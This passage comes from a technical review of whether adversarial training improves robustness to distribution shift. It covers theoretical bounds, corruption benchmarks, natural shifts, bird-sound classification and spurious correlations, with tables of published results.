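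That later experiment concerned pre-training, in which a model first learns from one large dataset and then continues on another (fine-tuning). For a pre-trained model whose worst-case loss around the first distribution Q₀ is at most τ, the theory gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le\tau+2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Since the loss never exceeds M, the bound is uninformative once TV reaches ½. ImageNet photographs and enlarged CIFAR-10 images hardly overlap, so TV should be close to 1. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet still helped a little. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy on CIFAR10-C was 69.69% after standard pre-training and about 70.6% after either kind of adversarial pre-training. With ℓ2 adversarial fine-tuning, adversarial pre-training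 raised accuracy from 71.87% to between 73.7% and 73.9%.

For text, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT and perturbed its word embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent words. They trained the model on data from one source and tested it on data from another.

| Training source → test source | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expert film reviews → long viewer reviews | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
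| Long viewer reviews → short expert reviews | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| Telephone transcripts → letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| Telephone transcripts → face-to-face speech | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |
| News headlines → other news text | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| Video captions → image captions | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |

The last two rows show correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100, and the others show accuracy. Most gains are between one and two points, and one result gets worse. These tests use real changes of source, so they are more direct evidence about domain shift than the tests with artificial corruptions. However, nobody measured whether these shifts lie inside the theorem's ball.

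Yi and colleagues also found that small embedding perturbations changed BERT's last-layer outputs less than those of a randomly initialised model. The outputs of RoBERTa, which had more pre-training than BERT, changed least. Yi and colleagues suggest this is why RoBERTa copes better with new text sources. But they compared only three models, so other effects of longer pre-training could explain RoBERTa's advantage equally well.

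### Shifts outside the ball

Yi and colleagues state that their bounds become vacuous for distant shifts, citing ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other renditions in which most pixels differ from those of photographs. No useful model can keep its loss nearly constant over a radius large enough to cover such a shift, so τ becomes too big. For images, the bound also fails at a small radius, because the number of cells is too big.

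Fixing the labels excludes other shifts. If changing a label has infinite transport cost, two distributions with different class proportions are infinitely far apart. Data from a clinic where a disease is twice as common therefore lies outside every ball of finite radius, even if the clinic uses the same scanner. If the proportions stay the same but an input now has a different label, the transport plan has to move an example of the new class to that input, usually over a long distance.

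A shift that changes a spurious correlation also lies far from the training distribution. Suppose 90% of the cows in the training data stand on grass and 10% on a beach, and these proportions are reversed in deployment. Turning the training distribution of cow photographs into the deployment distribution requires moving at least 80% of them from one background to the other. If that move has length d, W₁ between the two distributions is 0.8d and W∞ is d, and for real photographs d is far greater than 8/255. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, likewise argue that the small perturbations used in adversarial training make it less practical for background shifts.

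Pixel distance is also a poor measure of change in meaning. If an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value changes by 1, the largest distance possible, but a person would see the same stripes. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues found perturbations within 8/255 that made an image look like something else. A ball large enough to include ordinary shifts would therefore also include many inputs whose correct label has changed.

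### Shifts that apply one rule to every example

Later theory describes a shift by the operation that produces it, without a distance. In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) start with a set 𝒯 of transformations, such as rotations, and assume that each leaves the labels unchanged. They look for a classifier h that does well under the worst of them:

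$$\min_h\ \max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \Pr\big[h(T(x))\ne y\big]$$

The maximum is now outside the average, so the same transformation applies to every example. Suppose a classifier with its threshold at 0 sees two examples, −0.05 with a negative label and +0.05 with a positive one. An attacker who can move each example by 0.1, choosing the direction separately for each, makes the classifier wrong on both. A shared shift of 0.1 makes it wrong on only one. Shared changes are closer to the effect of a new camera or a change of lighting, and the model does not have to resist every combination of individual attacks.

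Montasser and colleagues show how many examples this requires. Their measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Let v be the VC dimension of all the combinations of a transformation followed by a classifier. To come within α of the best achievable worst-case error with probability 1 − q, it is enough to have on the order of

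$$\frac{v+\ln(1/q)}{\alpha^2}$$

examples. For linear transformations, which include rotations, translations and masking, v is no larger than the VC dimension of the classifiers alone, provided that they begin with an unrestricted linear layer. If that layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, transforming the input first by T gives W(Tx) = (WT)x, which is just another linear layer. How far the pixels move does not matter, so a large rotation needs no more data than a small one.

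Other transformations can require much more data. Montasser and colleagues construct cases in which the classifiers alone have a VC dimension of 1, but combining them with the transformations makes the VC dimension as large as desired. They also point out that, under mild conditions, for any two input distributions, some transformation turns one into the other. A rich enough set of transformations therefore covers every shift in the inputs that preserves the labels, but learning to handle them all may take far too much data.

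This guarantee has practical limits too. The VC dimension of a large network usually exceeds the number of training images, so the formula gives no useful error estimate. Every transformation in the set must also leave the label correct, which rules out turning handwritten digits upside down, since a 6 becomes a 9. The developer has to decide in advance which changes are harmless and likely. For cases where nobody knows, Montasser and colleagues offer a learning rule that aims for low error on as many of the transformations as possible.

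## Measured effects on corrupted and naturally shifted data

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to predict a network's accuracy on shifted images, so finding out how much adversarial training helps requires experiments. In these, adversarial training tends to raise accuracy on noisy images and lower it on foggy ones, and gains on artificial corruptions have often failed to carry over to newly collected photographs.

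### Test sets for shifted images

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the corruption tests that Yi and colleagues used. ImageNet-C uses photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Both tests apply 15 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as reduced contrast and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and researchers usually report the average accuracy across all corruptions and levels. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so any drop in accuracy between the two comes from the corruption.

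Small details of a test can greatly change its results. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet network on photographs with the strongest level of Gaussian noise. The network labelled 57% correctly when the researchers added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

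Other test sets contain real photographs or artwork. For ImageNetV2, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs in 2019 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-R changes the style, using cartoons and other renditions. These images have no clean originals to compare them with, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is harder to identify.

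### Effective and relative robustness

A model with higher clean accuracy usually has higher accuracy on shifted data too. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced two measures that help separate robustness from this general advantage. Write A_clean(f) and A_shift(f) for the accuracy of a model f on clean and shifted data. Let β(a) be the shifted accuracy that standard models with clean accuracy a typically reach, which researchers estimate by fitting a curve to many such models. Then

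$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

$$\text{relative robustness} = A_{\text{shift}}(f)-A_{\text{shift}}(f_{\text{std}})$$

where f_std is the same model after standard training.

Suppose an adversarially trained model scores 60% on clean data and 48% on shifted data. Standard models with 60% clean accuracy average 47% on the shifted data, so the adversarially trained model's effective robustness is +1 point. Its standard counterpart, which has a higher clean accuracy, scores 63% on the shifted data, so its relative robustness is −15 points. The adversarially trained model loses slightly less accuracy under the shift than expected from its clean accuracy, but its standard counterpart is the better choice for labeling the shifted data.

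### Results by type of corruption

Ford and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with the adversarially trained one that Mądry and colleagues had released. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
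| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% | −3.0 |
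| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

The average gain of 4.6 points depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. A test set with more weather corruptions and less noise would have shown an average loss. The effect varies even among types of blur, with a gain of 29 points for glass blur and slight losses for motion and defocus blur.

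Some of the robust network's losses reflect its lower accuracy on clean images, which is about 87%, compared with 95% for the standard network. Defocus blur lowers accuracy by roughly ten points for the standard network and four for the robust one, but the robust network still ends up less accurate because its clean accuracy is so much lower. Fog lowers accuracy by about five points for the standard network and 15 for the robust one, so adversarial training made the network more sensitive to fog. The damage grows with the severity of the corruption. Under the strongest contrast reduction, accuracy was 85.7% for the standard network and 55.3% for the robust one.

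Training on images with random Gaussian noise produced a similar pattern. With noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, average accuracy was 81.2%, slightly higher than with adversarial training. Accuracy was even higher on noisy images but fell to 58.9% on images with reduced contrast.

### How a small radius can protect against large noise

Ford and colleagues also explain why training on tiny perturbations improves accuracy under noise that is many times larger. Consider a linear classifier and an image at ℓ2 distance d from its decision boundary. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel moves the image in a random direction. Only the part of the move that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and this part has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,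 the error rate μ and the distance to the boundary are therefore

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. If training doubled the distance to the boundary, the error rate at this noise level would drop to about two in a million. A modest gain in robustness to worst-case perturbations can therefore greatly reduce errors under random ones.

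Networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicted. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

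The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for any classifier. If the error rate μ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This limits robustness around noisy images, but a network could still be robust around clean images and do badly in noise. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. It had apparently learned to threshold the pixel values, which cancels small changes but not larger ones.

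The formula does not cover fog and contrast changes, which alter many pixels together in a regular way instead of moving the image in a random direction.

### Choosing the radius

Ford and colleagues tested a network trained at a radius of 8/255, which is a common choice for resisting attacks but a poor one for corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks at a range of ℓ∞ radii. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255. A larger radius lowers clean accuracy, and past some point this loss outweighs the added protection. The model that best resists attacks is therefore usually not the best one for corrupted images.

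The results below use a radius tuned separately for each norm and dataset. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ImageNet-100-C is its corrupted version.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
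| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

The gain is eight to nine points on CIFAR-10-C but less than one on ImageNet-100-C. Kireev and colleagues chose the radii by accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the gains, but they report that choosing them on separate validation corruptions gave the same results.

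Adversarial training with the ℓ∞ norm also reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 16.6% to 10.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet-100, calibration error rose from 10.0% to 12.4% with the ℓ∞ norm and fell slightly, to 9.4%, with ℓ2.

AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each image, did better than adversarial training on both datasets, but the two approaches can be combined. Kireev and colleagues developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), a variant that perturbs values inside the network as well as the pixels. LPIPS uses a network's internal values to measure how different two images look. An exact search within an LPIPS region is slow because every internal change must correspond to an actual image. RLAT drops this requirement and takes a single gradient step. Adding it to AugMix raised corruption accuracy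 by about two points on both datasets, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training.

Kireev and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the gains. Penalising the slope of the loss at the clean image is nearly equivalent to adversarial training with a very small radius, but it had limited benefit, so it does not fully explain the gains. Adversarial training also behaves differently from noise augmentation. Gaussian noise of a given strength almost always has about the same length, so a network trained only on images with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss near that noise level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adding noise to only half the images mostly removed this problem and raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it lowers the worst loss over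 the whole ball of allowed perturbations, including the clean image at its centre.

The choice of radius may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and reduced contrast. Kireev and colleagues note that this study used existing robust models without adjusting the radius. Yi and colleagues trained with small radii and found large gains on ImageNet-C, though from an unusually low baseline. A well-chosen radius seems to avoid the harm on ImageNet images, but it is less clear that it brings much benefit.

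### A recent comparison without a standard baseline

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 versions of adversarial training on corrupted images. Its method, Generalist, trains two or three copies of a network on different tasks, such as clean images, ℓ∞ perturbations and ℓ2 perturbations. It regularly averages the copies' parameters and restarts every copy from that average. In the table, the two-copy version uses clean images and ℓ∞ perturbations. The last column is for CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of images in which a mild change gradually increases.

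| Method, on ResNet-18 | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain min-max loss | 84.32% | 44.37% | 75.20% | 83.35% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88% | 40.32% | 75.12% | 84.54% |
| RMC | 82.00% | 48.32% | 53.94% | 57.86% |
| Generalist, two copies | 89.09% | 46.07% | 77.67% | 85.68% |
| Generalist, three copies | 88.03% | 43.23% | 77.76% | 85.79% |

Robustness to attacks was a poor predictor of robustness to corruptions. RMC, a method for resisting attacks under several norms at once, had the highest accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but was more than 20 points behind on CIFAR-10-C. Its result on CIFAR-10-P is suspiciously low, since mild changes should not lower a robust network's accuracy by 24 points. An error in the evaluation, such as pixel values on the wrong scale, might explain it.

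Wang, Mo and colleagues attribute Generalist's lead to features that stay stable across tasks. On CIFAR-10, better clean accuracy could explain the lead just as well, because the version with three copies beats the plain loss by 3.7 points on clean images and by only 2.6 on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy rises by 2.6 points and accuracy on corrupted images by 7.6, so clean accuracy is less likely to be the whole explanation.

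The comparison has no row for standard training, so it can't show whether any of these methods has positive relative robustness, and results from other studies are an uncertain substitute. Wang, Mo and colleagues say they report CIFAR-10-C accuracy at the strongest severity. Yi and colleagues measured 57.75% at that severity for a standard ResNet34, which would make the plain loss, at 75.20%, about 17 points better. But Kireev and colleagues' robust ResNet-18, trained with the same radius, averaged only 73.8% over all five severities, and its accuracy at the strongest severity alone should be lower. The 75.20% may therefore be an average over severities. If it is, the right baseline would be Kireev and colleagues' 74.6%, and the gain would shrink to 0.6 points.

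### Natural shifts

The image results above all concern artificial corruptions. In 2020, Taori and colleagues ran the largest early test of whether such gains carry over to natural shifts, evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Most of the techniques they tested, including adversarial training, gave little or no effective robustness on newly collected test sets such as ImageNetV2. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap.

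When a model has no effective robustness, a drop in clean accuracy brings a similar drop on shifted data. Wang, Mo and colleagues report 64.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained adversarially with a radius of 4/255. A standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. If both follow the usual relation between clean and shifted accuracy, the robust network will also be roughly 12 points worse on the new photographs.

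Robustness does sometimes transfer. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which greater robustness to artificial blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs. This is plausible because the two kinds of blur are so similar. ImageNetV2 differs from the original test set in less obvious ways, and those differences have no apparent resemblance to small worst-case perturbations.

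The 2020 results may not hold for current models. The best robust ImageNet network described earlier, a Swin-L from 2024, has about 79% clean accuracy, so a robust model's clean accuracy no longer has to be as low as that of the models Taori and colleagues tested. But higher clean accuracy alone would not give the Swin-L positive effective robustness, and its standard counterpart has also improved.

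### Bird recordings

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the clearest evidence of a gain under a natural shift. It uses BirdSet, a benchmark whose training and test data differ greatly. The training recordings come from people who pointed a microphone at a particular bird, so they usually contain one clear call. The test recordings come from fixed devices in the field and contain wind, other noise and several species calling at once.

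The models receive each recording as a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Heinrich and colleagues perturbed the spectrogram rather than the sound wave, within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 after standardising the data. They compared two ways of finding the perturbation, each with a single gradient step. One raised the classification loss, and the other moved the network's internal representation of the recording away from the original. For the training loss, they used a version of TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which they adapted for recordings that contain several species.

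The table shows mean average precision, averaged over species. It is higher when a model ranks the recordings that contain a species above those that do not. ConvNeXt is a standard image network. AudioProtoPNet uses the same network but classifies a recording by comparing it with learned examples of each species' call. In both adversarial columns, the perturbations come from the search that raises the classification loss.

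| Test site | ConvNeXt, standard | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, standard | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

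The headline gain of 10.5% is the relative increase from 0.38 to 0.42. Still, the scores rise or stay the same in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and the shift is one that users of the system would face in practice. The search that targets internal representations gave smaller average gains, to 0.39 and 0.41.

Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each test site's recordings were from its training data. Gains tended to be larger at sites with larger shifts. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the search on internal representations and 0.43 for the search on the classification loss. With only seven sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so this is only weak evidence of a link.

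The attack results make it unlikely that the gains came from worst-case robustness. Heinrich and colleagues attacked the models with ten-step PGD and scored how much of their performance remained, from 0 for none to 1 for all. At a radius of 0.01, a tenth of the training radius, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.03 after standard training and 0.15 after adversarial training. At 0.05, every model scored below 0.01. Training with a single-step search had not made the models robust even at half the training radius, yet they still did better on the field recordings. Adversarial training helped more against attacks on the internal representation, raising AudioProtoPNet's score at a radius of 0.05 from 0.02 to 0.56.

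The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from perturbing the input, because the standard models also lacked AWP, which may improve generalisation by itself. Both searches were used with AWP, so the difference between their results suggests that the choice of input perturbation matters. Heinrich and colleagues chose the radius using field recordings from an eighth site. A developer with no data resembling the target domain would have to guess the radius.

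### Why noise and fog give opposite results

One explanation concerns spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Fine grain has a high frequency, and a gradual change from a dark corner to a bright one has a low frequency. Pixel noise adds a lot of high-frequency variation and blur removes it, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

Dong Yin and colleagues tested this explanation in 2019. They added single-frequency wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images and measured the errors each one caused. A standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest ones, which matches the results for noise and fog. Training with Gaussian noise had the same effect.

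A simple example suggests how this could happen. Suppose the fur in a photograph of a cat varies by 4/255 from pixel to pixel, and the cat's outline differs from the background by 60/255. A perturbation with a radius of 8/255 can erase or reverse the fur pattern, but it leaves the outline with a contrast of at least 44/255. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to rely on the outline. That helps under strong noise, which hides the fur but leaves the outline visible. But if the contrast of the whole image falls to a tenth, the outline differs from the background by only 6/255, a difference small enough that the model has learned to ignore it. Yi and colleagues suspected that a similar effect caused their own losses on fog and contrast.

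The example also illustrates the second explanation, that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. For instance, they tend to classify an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The same year, Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu found that adversarially trained networks did better than standard networks on images with altered textures, but worse on images cut into patches and shuffled, a change that keeps the texture but destroys the shape.

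It is less clear that the greater reliance on shape causes the robustness to corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images repainted in the style of random artworks, which makes texture useless as a cue. Kireev and colleagues found that this kind of training raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-C from 47.5% to 53.7%, more than adversarial training did. But in 2021 Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues separated the effect of varied styles from the effect of shape preference, and concluded that the varied styles improved robustness and the shape preference was only a by-product.

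Even when a model relies less on texture, it can still depend on the background instead of the object. Wang, Mo and colleagues used heat maps to show which parts of an image most influenced a prediction. One adversarially trained network labelled an aeroplane as a bird, apparently because of the blue sky behind it. They chose their examples from images that their own method, Generalist, got right and competing methods got wrong, so the heat maps are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

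## When training data contain misleading correlations

Heat maps can suggest that a model relies on the background, but testing this properly requires images with controlled backgrounds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made such a dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. It has become a standard test for reliance on spurious features.

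### Waterbirds and accuracy by group

The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. This gives four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, about 1,060 waterbirds on water, about 180 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the background no longer predicts the label.

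Average accuracy can hide a failure on a small group, so researchers also report accuracy by group. If Acc_g is the accuracy on group g and there are G groups,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{group-averaged accuracy}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathrm{Acc}_g$$

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the second measure adjusted accuracy. Suppose a model scores 99% on landbirds on land, 95% on waterbirds on water, 80% on landbirds on water and 60% on waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy is 60% and its group average is 83.5%. Weighting the groups by their share of the training data gives 96.9%, because the 56 waterbirds on land get very little weight.

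Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50 with standard training, which reached 97.3% average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, but 60.0% in the worst group. The network had fitted every training image, including the rare ones. When they added a strong penalty on the squared size of the weights, average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. The penalised network could no longer fit every training image, and it made most of its errors on the rare groups.

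That result is a reason for caution about adversarial training, which also penalises the weights, at least in a linear model. Whether the penalty increases reliance on a spurious feature depends on the norm.

### One core feature and one spurious feature

Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the core feature and x₂ the spurious one, and both features usually equal y. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same predictions. Their Euclidean lengths are 1 and 0.71, so ℓ2 adversarial training, which penalises that length, pushes the model to spread its weight across both features. Their ℓ1 norms are both 1, so ℓ∞ adversarial training penalises them equally. If x₂ is instead usually 2y, the weights (0, 0.5) give the same predictions as (1, 0) with an ℓ1 norm of only 0.5, so ℓ∞ training pushes weight towards the spurious feature.

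*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for data with more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and adversarial training with a small enough radius picks the set with the smallest dual norm.

With plenty of noisy data, the penalty competes with accuracy. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived the expected adversarial loss for linear regression on Gaussian data:

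$$L(w)=\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2$$

Here σ² is the mean squared error without perturbation and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. Let y equal x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let x₁ have a standard deviation of 1, x₂ a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them be ρ. Then

$$\sigma^2=(1-w_1)^2-2\rho s(1-w_1)w_2+s^2w_2^2+0.01$$

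Standard training gives the weights (1, 0), since x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known. Adversarial training lowers w₁ below 1, which leaves an error that x₂ can partly correct. At w₂ = 0, increasing w₂ slightly reduces the error ρs times as fast as increasing w₁ by the same amount.

Under ℓ2 perturbations, a small weight w₂ on the spurious feature x₂ adds almost no penalty, because it barely changes √(w₁² + w₂²). The model therefore always uses the spurious feature to some extent. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, a unit of weight adds the same penalty on either feature, so the model uses x₂ only if ρs is greater than 1. If ρ = 0.9, the correlation between two balanced ±1 variables that agree 95% of the time, the scale s of the spurious feature must exceed 1.11.

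Minimising the loss with ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5 gives these weights:

| Perturbations | Scale of x₂ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error, correlation 0.9 | Error, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.168 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.054 | 0.406 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.102 |

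The last column gives the error after a shift that removes the correlation. In the first ℓ2 row, the error becomes almost six times as large. More than half of the new error comes from the smaller core weight, which added little error in training because the spurious feature compensated for it.

A larger radius increases the spurious weight only up to a point. Ribeiro and colleagues show that every weight becomes zero once the radius exceeds a threshold, which in this example, at scale 1, is about 1.25 for ℓ∞ and 1.68 for ℓ2. They also compared the norms on medical data with ten variables. The ℓ∞ weights were almost the same as those of the Lasso, which drops some variables, while the ℓ2 weights resembled those of ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights.

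### The five-feature model

Moayeri and colleagues reached similar conclusions with two core and three spurious features. Their theorem gives the loss for any norm. They found the differences between norms by minimising that loss numerically, although the paper's summary presents some of these differences as theoretical results. They measured reliance on spurious features by those features' share of the squared weights.

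With ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, the spurious share rose with the radius. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on them, so the model does better by using features the attacker has left unchanged. Under the ℓ1 norm, the penalty depends on the largest weight, which pushes all the weights towards the same size. At large radii, the spurious share therefore levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious.

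An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by the full radius at once, so spreading weight across features offers no protection. Under this norm, the model ignored the spurious features until Moayeri and colleagues increased the scale of those features. Moayeri and colleagues then broke the correlations and compared each model with one trained on the core features alone. Under all three norms, the model with access to all the features was consistently more sensitive to the shift. The ℓ∞ comparison used spurious features at three times their original scale.

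### Tests on images

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 existing adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. For each architecture, five networks had been trained with ℓ2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five with ℓ∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Two standard networks served as baselines.

ImageNet-9, a test with nine broad classes, places each object on a background from another image. In one version the new background comes from the same class, and in the other it comes from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a model relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger drop than the baseline, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

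On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between images with the usual background and images with the opposite one was larger than the baseline's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In both tests, the gaps tended to grow with the radius. The evidence that ℓ2 training does harm is consistent, but the ℓ∞ results are split so evenly that they could easily arise if there were no general effect.

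In the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues kept each ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new final layer on the birds. The result therefore concerns the features of robust ImageNet networks. Adversarial training on the bird images themselves, which the test did not include, might behave differently. The most robust networks were also much weaker overall. The ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5 had 56.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% after standard training, so its features may simply describe birds less well.

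Another test added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the damage. Networks trained with a larger ℓ2 radius were less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. The ℓ∞ networks showed the same trend on a dataset with ten classes but not on one with a thousand. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with a thousand classes, a smaller change can make a background resemble that of a wrong class, which corresponds to a smaller scale in the linear model.

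Moayeri and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy across the networks, while on ObjectNet the fraction was lower for the robust networks. They attribute the difference to spurious features, because ObjectNet breaks the link between object and background that the corruptions in ImageNet-C leave intact. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, which could hurt robust networks for reasons unrelated to spurious features. The comparison also included only two standard networks, which is too few to establish what accuracy on ObjectNet to expect at a given clean accuracy.

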